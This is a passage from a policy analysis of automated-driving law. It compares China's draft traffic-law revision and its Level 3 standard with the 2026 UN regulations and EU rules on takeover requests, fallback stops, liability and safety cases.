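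The ministry published a draft of the standard in February 2026. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) described it as a stricter rule that would require cars to pull over. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) noted that the draft would bring Level 3 cars closer to SAE Level 4.

That observation is correct, and it raises an issue similar to the dispute over SAE International's definitions. If a Chinese Level 3 car could always reach the roadside without help, it would count as SAE Level 4, but Chinese regulators would still call it Level 3. The two classifications are compatible only if the car sometimes fails to reach the roadside, for instance on a bridge with no shoulder. Sun did present reaching the roadside as the aim of the manoeuvre, which allows for such failures.

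The Chinese approach is better for road safety than leaving the matter to the definition of a level. A manufacturer cannot justify a stop in the middle lane by saying that its system can do no better. A system that can only follow its own lane would need better sensors and software to cross traffic to the shoulder, which will make Level 3 cars more expensive.

The system must also switch on and off safely, and the car must show clearly whether the system is ready, active or disengaged. These signals matter legally in China because the driver's responsibility for an offence depends on the system's state. The manufacturer must also explain the car's automation level, its limits and how the user's role changes. It can do this through its website and the car's display as well as the manual, according to 北京青年报's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026).

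SAE International has no procedure for checking a manufacturer's choice of level. Under the Chinese standard, inspectors examine the company's safety management and its safety file on the vehicle. An independent laboratory then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on roads. The test scenarios include electric bicycles, which Sun gave as an example of adapting the tests to Chinese traffic. He said the core requirements remain consistent with the UN's new global regulation, whose drafting China led.

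### How the draft law separates automation from assistance

The existing Road Traffic Safety Law took effect in 2004. On 25 August 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's top legislature, began its first reading of a revision with a separate chapter on automated vehicles. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law revisions* (2026) describes the revision as more substantial than the amendments of 2007, 2011 and 2021.

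The legislature published the text three days later and invited comments until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Chinese bills normally go through three readings, and no second reading had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The draft's final article still leaves the law's start date blank. The mandatory standard could therefore take effect before the law does.

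Article 95 of *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation of the bill, defines an automated vehicle as one that continuously performs the whole driving task in place of the driver within its design operating conditions. A driver assistance function helps the driver with only part of that task. The ordinary rules for human drivers apply to cars that have only driver assistance and to automated vehicles whose system is off.

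These definitions group Levels 3 and 4 and separate both from Level 2. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, defends this division in an interview with 刘 (2026) in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*. He argues that rules written for conventional vehicles cannot apply directly when the system, rather than the user, is driving.

The division avoids the boundary between conditional and full automation, as the British Act does. But a person in a Level 3 car, unlike a passenger in a Level 4 taxi, is still expected to take over when the car requests it, and the draft's chapter on automated vehicles contains no rules about this role. It does not mention takeover requests, set a transition period or specify the consequences for a driver who ignores a request. The mandatory standard specifies what the car must do if the driver ignores a request, but it cannot determine whether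 the driver has broken the law.

The draft bans drivers from making handheld calls or watching videos. Drivers who cause a crash by doing so face a fine of 200 to 500 yuan and may lose their licence for three months. The draft does not specify whether the ban applies to the driver of a Level 3 car while the system is on. The definitions suggest that it should not, since the system is doing all the driving, but without an express exemption drivers cannot be sure.

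Article 96 requires an automated vehicle to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before the manufacturer can get permission to produce it. The manufacturer must also ensure that the system cannot be switched on outside its design operating conditions, including in unsuitable weather. In the earlier German example of a downpour, a driver might be at fault for missing "obvious circumstances", but the Chinese draft has no equivalent duty for drivers. Article 96 covers only switching the system on, so if a storm began halfway through a journey, safety would still depend on the car's takeover request and its fallback.

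Nobody may alter an automated driving function without authorisation. The penalties for doing so, or for adding an automated driving system to a registered car, include confiscating any illegal gains and fining the offender two to ten times that amount. If the owner cannot restore the car to its original condition, the authorities must scrap it.

The draft also requires manufacturers to train owners and to describe the system's operating conditions truthfully. Zheng hopes this will stop companies from exaggerating what their cars can do, since some drivers have trusted driver assistance too much and failed to take over in an emergency. Cui Dongshu, a senior figure in the China Passenger Car Association, told Wu that carmakers would no longer be able to play word games. This may be optimistic, because the advertising rule concerns the operating conditions of automated driving functions and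 so applies less clearly to a company that makes only Level 2 cars and gives them a misleading name.

### Cars with assistance only

The new liability rule will not cover most of the market. According to ministry data reported by China Daily, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars sold in China in the first half of 2026 had Level 2 systems. Drivers of those cars remain responsible for any offence, even when the system is steering and braking.

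A company with a very capable system can therefore avoid responsibility for traffic offences by selling it as driver assistance, just as it could in Britain by not seeking authorisation. The incentive is probably stronger in China, because selling the system as Level 3 would expose the company to both the fines and demanding tests.

China is partly addressing this by regulating driver assistance more strictly. From 1 January 2027, a separate mandatory standard applies to systems that combine steering with speed control, including those that follow a navigation route. It sets requirements for functions, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). These rules should make Level 2 cars safer and crashes easier to investigate, but the driver remains responsible no matter how much of the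 driving the system does.

### Who answers for a traffic offence

Under the rule in Article 97 that attracted the most attention, the police deal with the manufacturer or importer if an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule while its system is active. A company that thinks the offence was unrelated to the system has to prove it.

If a Level 3 car drives itself through a red light, the company is responsible unless it can prove otherwise. The owner does not have to show that the software misread the signal. The company might avoid responsibility for a missing number plate, which has nothing to do with driving. Its case would be harder to prove if the driver pressed the accelerator while the system continued to steer, as George McGee did in Florida. The company would then need detailed records to show that the driver caused the speeding.

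Placing the burden on the manufacturer is sensible because it designed the system and has better access to the data. This also spares owners from hiring experts to contest a small fine.

The size of the penalty is less clear. The ordinary fine for breaking a traffic rule would be 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 yuan in serious cases, but the article that sets it applies to drivers, owners and managers of vehicles. Article 103 leaves offences by automated vehicles to later measures from the Ministry of Public Security. If the ordinary fines applied, a single offence would cost a manufacturer very little. But if a software fault led 100,000 cars to commit one offence each, fines of 200 yuan would total 20 million yuan.

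Article 101 requires the authorities to order a company to suspend or stop the use of an automated driving system if a risk assessment shows that it endangers road safety. This sanction resembles California's power to restrict Waymo's permit, and it is likely to influence companies much more than fines.

Unlike the British Act, the draft does not expressly give the user immunity. 武 concludes that car owners will no longer be responsible for offences committed while an approved system is active, which is the natural reading of Article 97. But the article covers only offences that lead to administrative penalties such as fines. The chapter has no rule on criminal charges after a fatal crash, so it would not settle a case like the prosecution of Uber's backup driver.

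### Who compensates the victims of a crash

The draft does not make carmakers pay for every crash involving a Level 3 car, although news reports that they will be liable can give that impression. Its chapter on automated vehicles makes liability insurance compulsory but leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. It encourages manufacturers and owners to buy additional commercial cover, but does not repeat the pilot's minimum of 5 million yuan.

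Article 91 sets the general rules on compensation. The compulsory insurer pays first, up to a limit. If two motor vehicles collide, the party at fault pays the rest. If a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist who was not at fault, the "motor vehicle party" pays the rest. That party's share falls if the pedestrian or cyclist was partly to blame, and cannot exceed 10 per cent if the motor vehicle party was not at fault.

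The draft does not specify whether the motor vehicle party is the owner, the person in the driving seat or the manufacturer when an automated system was driving. Suppose a Level 3 car hits a pedestrian on a crossing while its system is on, and the damages exceed the insurance limit. The manufacturer would answer for the traffic offence of failing to give way, but the owner might still have to pay the compensation above that limit. Under Article 93, manufacturers and sellers are liable for crashes that defective products cause, so the owner or the pedestrian could also claim against the manufacturer. That claim would depend on showing a defect, and Article 97's burden of proof applies only to traffic offences.

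When two cars collide, compensation depends on fault. Running a red light is normally strong evidence of fault, but if the software was driving, the manufacturer would be responsible for the offence, while the compensation claim might be against the owner. A court could protect the victim by treating the software's mistake as the fault of the vehicle's side as a whole, but the draft does not require this.

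| Situation | Traffic offence | Compensation beyond the compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system on | Manufacturer or importer, unless it proves that the offence had nothing to do with the system | The "motor vehicle party", whom the draft does not identify in this case; the manufacturer if there was a defect |
| Automated system off | Driver | The ordinary rules for human drivers; the manufacturer if there was a defect |
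| Car with driver assistance only | Driver | The ordinary rules for human drivers; the manufacturer if there was a defect |

Cui told 武 that the draft revision would provide a legal basis for deciding responsibility for crashes. This is only partly true. The police could use the finding of an offence as evidence, but the draft would not settle how compensation is divided. Zheng argues that rules based on a driver's fault need adjusting once a system is driving. The draft makes that adjustment for fines but not yet for compensation. British law, under which the insurer pays first, is clearer about compensation.

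### Systems that switch off just before impact

The manufacturer's responsibility depends on the system being active, so a system that switches off a second before a crash could leave the driver responsible. 武 reports that this worries people across the industry and that regulators will need to clarify it. American investigators had already found that Tesla's Autopilot often stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

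A late shutdown can have an innocent cause, such as a system failure or a frightened driver grabbing the wheel and switching the system off. At 80 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in one second, which leaves almost no room to avoid a collision. A literal reading of the draft would still treat that driver like someone who had been driving the whole way.

The first safeguard is a data recorder. Automated vehicles must have one that meets a national standard in force since January 2026, according to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems*. The record should help investigators reconstruct what happened before a crash. Article 98 lets the police retrieve data after a crash that happens while the system is active. Article 87 also lets them retrieve electronic data from vehicles in any crash, so they could still use that power if a manufacturer argued that Article 98 did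 not apply because the system had already switched off.

A recorder can establish when control changed, but not who should be responsible for what followed. The mandatory standard is more useful for deciding responsibility, because it requires exits from automated driving to be safe and requires a Level 3 car to stop itself if its driver does not respond. A system that disengaged in front of a stationary lorry would appear to breach both requirements. The victim could use that breach as evidence of a defect, and the authorities could suspend the system.

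These safeguards work less well when the driver switches the system off by intervening. Suppose the car starts to turn the wrong way into a one-way street and the driver takes the wheel half a second before hitting another vehicle. The system may have exited as designed, although its earlier driving caused the crash. The British Act gives such a driver some protection, but the Chinese draft gives none. The draft could discourage drivers from intervening, since the manufacturer would remain responsible for the offence if the driver did nothing.

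The Ministry of Public Security could close much of this gap in its measures under Article 103 by presuming that the system was responsible for any offence committed within a few seconds after it switches off, unless the manufacturer proves that the driver caused it. The American 30-second reporting window would be too long, because drivers can make many mistakes of their own in that time. A shorter period based on how long drivers take to regain control after they first touch the wheel or brake would fit the evidence better.

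## The United Nations regulations of 2026

A carmaker selling the same Level 3 car in Germany, Britain and China would have to meet three sets of rules about the car and three about the person sitting in it. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which are intended to harmonize the rules about the car. The two have the same technical requirements but bind countries in different ways.

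The older UN Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping. Regulation 185 applies to automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, within whatever operating domain the manufacturer declares. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

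### Who is bound, and from when

The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China, and it has no direct legal effect. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member should start a process to bring some or all of it into national law. A member that decides it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons in writing. Countries can use the regulation with either type approval or self-certification.

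The United States supported the text but has not yet turned it into binding rules. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on an update to its voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. The comment period runs until July 2027.

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. A carmaker with approval in Germany could therefore sell the same system in Japan without a second assessment, provided both countries apply the regulation. A member can opt out by giving notice that it disagrees with the regulation or does not intend to apply it from the start.

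The regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when the period ends, at the end of January 2027. UN News reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, which doesn't match the notice.

Vague wording matters more under mutual recognition, because one authority's lenient interpretation can put a car on the roads of many countries. At a drafting session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that merely receive another country's approval. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

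### Systems with and without a fallback user

Both instruments classify automated driving features by whether they need a fallback user. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, an ADSF-1 feature needs a person who will resume driving when asked, and an ADSF-2 feature does not.

ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to SAE Level 3, and ADSF-2 covers Levels 4 and 5. The British Act and the Chinese draft law instead group Levels 3 and 4. The UN grouping suits type approval because an authority must examine any handover to a person, whereas the size of the operating domain only changes how much driving the authority must examine.

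The SAE standard allows a fallback user to be outside the vehicle. The UN definitions require the person to be inside it, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares the legal terms of many countries. A company whose empty cars relied on a remote employee to take over in an emergency could therefore not call that employee a fallback user under the UN definitions, and would have to show that the cars were safe without one.

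The UN rules largely leave other kinds of remote help for later. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed sorting such help into four categories: switching a feature off remotely, managing a fleet, giving the car information, and driving it. It also suggested considering new requirements for what a car should do when expected help does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

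### Readiness and the takeover request

An ADSF-1 system must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. The user must be correctly seated, able to drive, and in contact with the steering control before the handover is complete. The system must also assess whether the user is "suitably engaged", which depends partly on where they are looking.

The drafters argued over whether the rule about gaze should accept a look at "a" driving task relevant area, as in an earlier version, or "the" driving task relevant area, as in the final one. In guidance proposed alongside the change, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) defined the area as a set of zones: the windscreen, the front side windows, the mirrors and the instrument display. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which publishes summaries of the drafting papers, a glance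 at one zone might be enough in some situations, while others might require glances at several.

Suppose a car asks its user to take over because a lorry is blocking the lane. A user who looks only at the speedometer has looked at a relevant zone without seeing the lorry. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed that the user should also have to show an appropriate response to the handover. They would replace the requirement to touch the steering wheel with a requirement to be in a physical position to operate the controls. The takeover experiments support emphasising the user's response over contact with the wheel.

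The UN texts call the handover a "deactivation procedure". When the system begins one, it in effect issues a takeover request. The same five parties say the adopted text doesn't clearly define when the procedure begins. They want to specify that an early notice to get ready does not start it.

The starting point could matter a great deal in court. Suppose a car tells its user to prepare 30 seconds before a motorway exit and issues the request to take over 15 seconds later. A manufacturer defending a claim would want to count from the first message, which gives 30 seconds of warning, while the user would count from the request, which gives 15. Under a national law that gives users a protected period, the choice of starting point might determine whether anyone committed an offence.

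The five parties' other proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would require a visible signal together with a sound or vibration, stronger warnings if the user does not react, and an end to entertainment on the car's screens once the handover begins. Regulation 157 already contains similar rules for lane keeping systems. The proposals suggest that the broader regulation, which builds on Regulation 157, is less specific about warnings.

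The change requests refer to "the time available for transition" and do not specify it in seconds. A flexible period is consistent with the takeover experiments, but the manufacturer must then justify the period it chooses, and the authority must judge that choice.

### When nobody responds

If the fallback user is unavailable or does not respond, an ADSF-1 vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, according to Autocrypt. This is the UN counterpart of SAE International's minimal risk condition.

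The five parties evidently thought the adopted wording left gaps. One of their change requests would make an ADSF-1 system fall back to a mitigated risk condition whenever there is too little time for a safe handover or it has failed to complete one, so that the car is not handed to someone unprepared. Another request would make the system end the procedure and stop the car if the user is still not suitably engaged when the available time runs out.

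A user might respond to a request to take over by putting both hands on the wheel while still watching a film. If touching the wheel completed the handover, the car would be under the control of someone not looking at the road. Under the proposed wording, the system would keep control and stop the car. Most readers of the regulation would probably expect that result anyway, but the proposals would make it harder for a manufacturer to argue otherwise.

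A related problem can arise in an ADSF-2 car with ordinary controls, where the passenger does not have to drive but may ask to. The five parties warned that the adopted text could be misread as obliging the system to begin a handover whenever a user requests one. They proposed that the system should begin a handover only after judging that the user is available to drive. Otherwise, a passenger who had just woken up could press a button at motorway speed and make the car depend on them to drive.

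### Whether the mitigated risk condition sets a minimum

A motorway system that can only stop in its lane is a test of whether the UN condition avoids Smith's objection to a circular definition of minimal risk. The system should fail on a road with an open shoulder if the condition sets a minimum, but pass if the condition only describes what the system can achieve.

Several documents support the weaker reading. In April 2026 SAE International, which took part in the drafting, pointed out that when a car reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, the regulation does not require this to be reported as a failure to reach that condition, and that the regulation does not define an "unsafe stop location", according to GlobalAutoRegs. On that reading, a car can be in a mitigated risk condition even if it is in a dangerous place.

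If the car got into a conflict with other traffic on the way to its stop, that would not have to be reported as a failed stop either. A pullover like the Cruise taxi's in San Francisco would presumably be reportable as a collision instead.

Canada's proposal of September 2026 would replace the phrase "end states" in the safety case requirements with "possible vehicle resting positions", giving a stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space as examples. It would also require the system to select a condition as well as attempt to reach it, which implies a choice between better and worse stops, although the proposal still lists a stop in the lane as a possible position.

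There is some evidence of a minimum standard for the fallback. A table in an annex gives a deceleration figure of 4 metres per second squared, the same as the normal limit in Regulation 157, but this concerns how hard the car brakes, not where it stops. SAE International also proposed guidance under which a system leaving its operating domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. This would require the system only to try, and guidance cannot add obligations that the regulation lacks.

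In July 2026, the drafters removed provisions about the chosen stop location from the draft guidance. They added that a car fails if it does not reach a safe state "in accordance with the manufacturers defined response" in its safety case. They postponed the question of how to treat a car that is hit because of where it stopped.

The manufacturer therefore largely sets the standard for a stop in its safety case, subject to the authority's acceptance. If a car stops in its lane after losing its main sensors, it meets the standard if the manufacturer specified that response, but fails if the manufacturer committed to reaching an open shoulder. The lane-only motorway system would pass or fail depending on whether the authority believed that stopping in live traffic was compatible with the regulation's general safety requirement.

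As under the British Act, somebody other than the manufacturer has to agree, but this does not set a common minimum. Two authorities could judge the same stop differently, and every country that applied Regulation 185 would have to accept the more lenient decision. China's mandatory standard gives manufacturers a clearer target because it expects a Level 3 car to aim for the side of the road.

The new adjective, "mitigated", is at least more accurate than "minimal", which suggests that no lower risk was possible. "Mitigated" means only that the car has reduced the risk.

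### Two disputes over where the line falls

The drafters never settled whether ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 vehicles should meet different standards when they stop. An early version of the guidance apparently suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard, because ADSF-1 vehicles have a fallback user. This is surprising, since a car with nobody ready to move it would seem to need a better stopping place. On 26 April 2026, SAE International proposed correcting the passage. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that SAE's version would require both types to aim for a safe location when they leave the operating domain.

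Four days later, experts preparing another part of the guidance recommended deleting an explanation of how the two types would handle their stops, saying the group had not fully explored the differences. The regulation went to a vote in June with that question unresolved, although its whole classification is based on whether there is a fallback user.

In October the United Kingdom still had open questions about how to define the mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risks, and what a car must do after reaching it. The British paper listed collisions among the reasons for entering the condition, and a collision had triggered the Cruise taxi's pullover.

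The other dispute concerned the boundary with driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a proposal, submitted by Germany and the United Kingdom in December 2025, to let an automated system fall back to assisted driving. Under such a rule, a Level 3 car could hand over to a person while a Level 2 system continued to steer and control the speed.

There is a reasonable case for this, because someone who has just looked up from a book at 120 km/h may manage better with assistance than if they had to take over the entire driving task at once. If they drift towards the next lane, the assistance can correct the steering while they work out what is happening.

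The person may not notice the change of role, because the wheel keeps moving and the car stays in its lane as before. But they now have to watch the road and are responsible for what happens. Regulation 157 avoids this risk by handing the whole driving task back to the person. A clear signal and a short limit on the assisted phase might reduce the confusion, but a court would have to reconstruct three periods instead of two.

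The drafters listed transitions between automated and assisted driving for the second phase of their work. Under a proposal by the same five parties, the system would gradually reduce its control as the user took over, and could increase it again if the car became unsafe. This raises a similar difficulty even without a separate assistance mode. Under the UN definitions, a person who performs any part of the driving task is a driver, while an automated driving system performs all of it, so a gradual handover would fit neither definition neatly for a few seconds.

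A new working group is due to begin the second phase in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. The forum expects to vote on the guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for about two months before authorities have agreed guidance on how to apply it.

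### What the European Union means by "fully automated"

The European Union already had rules for approving driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which the Commission has since amended, covers "fully automated vehicles". This term is much narrower than SAE International's "full automation", which means Level 5.

As adopted in 2022, the regulation covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, carrying them on a predefined route between fixed points, and parking within predefined facilities. It defines an automated driving system as one that works in a specific operating domain. A shuttle that circles a business park at 20 km/h could count as fully automated under EU law and as Level 4 under the SAE standard.

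The table sets the terms side by side. The matches are inferences from the definitions.

| SAE level | United Nations rules of 2026 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, with the fallback user in the car | ADSF-1 | Not covered |
| 3, with a remote fallback user | No matching type | Not covered |
| 4 | ADSF-2 | "Fully automated", for the three listed uses |
| 5 | ADSF-2 | No approval for driving everywhere |

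The EU regulation avoids the takeover problem by requiring fully automated vehicles that also have a driver's seat and a manual mode to change modes only at a standstill. Nobody has to take over a moving car, so there is no takeover period in which to dispute who was driving. This is less convenient, since a car that drove itself along a motorway would have to stop before its owner could drive it into town.

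The Commission also barred remote operators from driving the vehicle. An operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes and, after the vehicle has stopped itself, may prompt it to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car to move at 3 km/h resembles what the regulation allows, but Tesla's practice of steering taxis remotely at up to 16 km/h would not be allowed.

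The Commission's rules define a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash", which leaves the choice of place as open as the UN rules do. The two sets of rules differ more in their general benchmark. The Commission treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, while the UN rules require at least the safety of a competent and careful driver. The UN benchmark, like the one in the British draft principles, is above average human driving, so it is probably harder to meet than the Commission's.

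### The safety case

Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the automated driving system. It must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and combine the results in a safety case. The law firm Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Authorities can examine the evidence, check that the simulations are credible and ask for further tests.

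For an ADSF-1 feature, the manufacturer would have to argue that the car detects an unready user, warns a ready one in time and stops if the warning fails. The European Commission has proposed guidance that participants in tests of such features should reflect the range of likely users and should not all be engineers. The volunteers in the takeover experiments did not fully reflect that range either.

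When a test is fixed, manufacturers can more easily design a system just to pass it. Regulators also could not write a test for every road and every kind of failure. A safety case can cover more, but its value depends on who reviews it. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The warning is more serious for the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, than for countries with type approval.

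Consumer Reports also objected that a comparison with a competent and careful driver means little without objective criteria. The draft guidance contains no such criteria. It calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept, allows for national differences and favors no single method. One company might measure its system against crash statistics and another against a model of how quickly a good driver brakes, which would make their results hard to compare.

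Japan noted in October 2026 that when a system uses a single AI model for everything from detecting the road to choosing a manoeuvre, investigators may be unable to reproduce its decision or find the root cause of a crash. The manufacturer can still test the system's behaviour extensively, but will struggle to explain why the system failed to detect that a person needed to take over.

### Monitoring after sale and the data recorder

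Manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of the most serious events, follow up with a short-term report, and report periodically on wider trends. Reportable events include a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. The manufacturer's safety case defines much of what counts as reaching that condition, so a vague safety case could lead to fewer reports.

Consumer Reports wanted American reports to state the distance driven, whether the car had issued a takeover request, whether it had left its operating domain and whether remote staff were involved. These details would make it possible to calculate how often handovers fail, which no regulator can yet do from public data. In October the European Commission proposed adding a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and separating the duties of the company that designs a system from those of the company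 that operates it.

Every vehicle must have a data storage system for automated driving. A late amendment requires vehicles to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The images could help settle arguments about what an attentive person would have seen.

Seven seconds of images would have covered the whole Tempe crash, but would not always cover a handover. If a car issues a takeover request and crashes 12 seconds later, the images begin five seconds after the request, and a court would need other entries in the record to establish what the user had been told. The United Kingdom has also pointed out that the rules do not provide for recording when someone switches a feature off remotely.

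### What is left to national law

The UN instruments regulate vehicles and do not allocate liability. National law determines who may read the recorded data, and SAE International's proposed guidance on crashes after sale also refers to the law of the country where the crash happened. In 2022, the European Commission likewise left member states to regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate in traffic.

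The user of an ADSF-1 car with a single approval could therefore have a different legal position in each country. Suppose the car drives into floodwater without issuing a takeover request. Its log would be the same in Germany and Britain, but a German user might be at fault for failing to notice obvious circumstances, while the user of an authorised car in Britain would have immunity once the Act is in force.

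The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the regulations, but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility "should not be transferred to the user" while an automated system is driving. He wanted the fallback user's role to be transparent and consistent across legal systems, and warned against underestimating what it demands of people.

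The UN definitions make the fallback user's role more consistent, because every country that adopts them will use the term in the same way when it approves a car. They do not establish what duties a fallback user has to other road users. Such a rule would naturally belong in the UN conventions on road traffic, but these do not include one either. The 1968 convention treats its requirement for a driver as satisfied while a compliant automated system is in use, but does not define the system as the driver.
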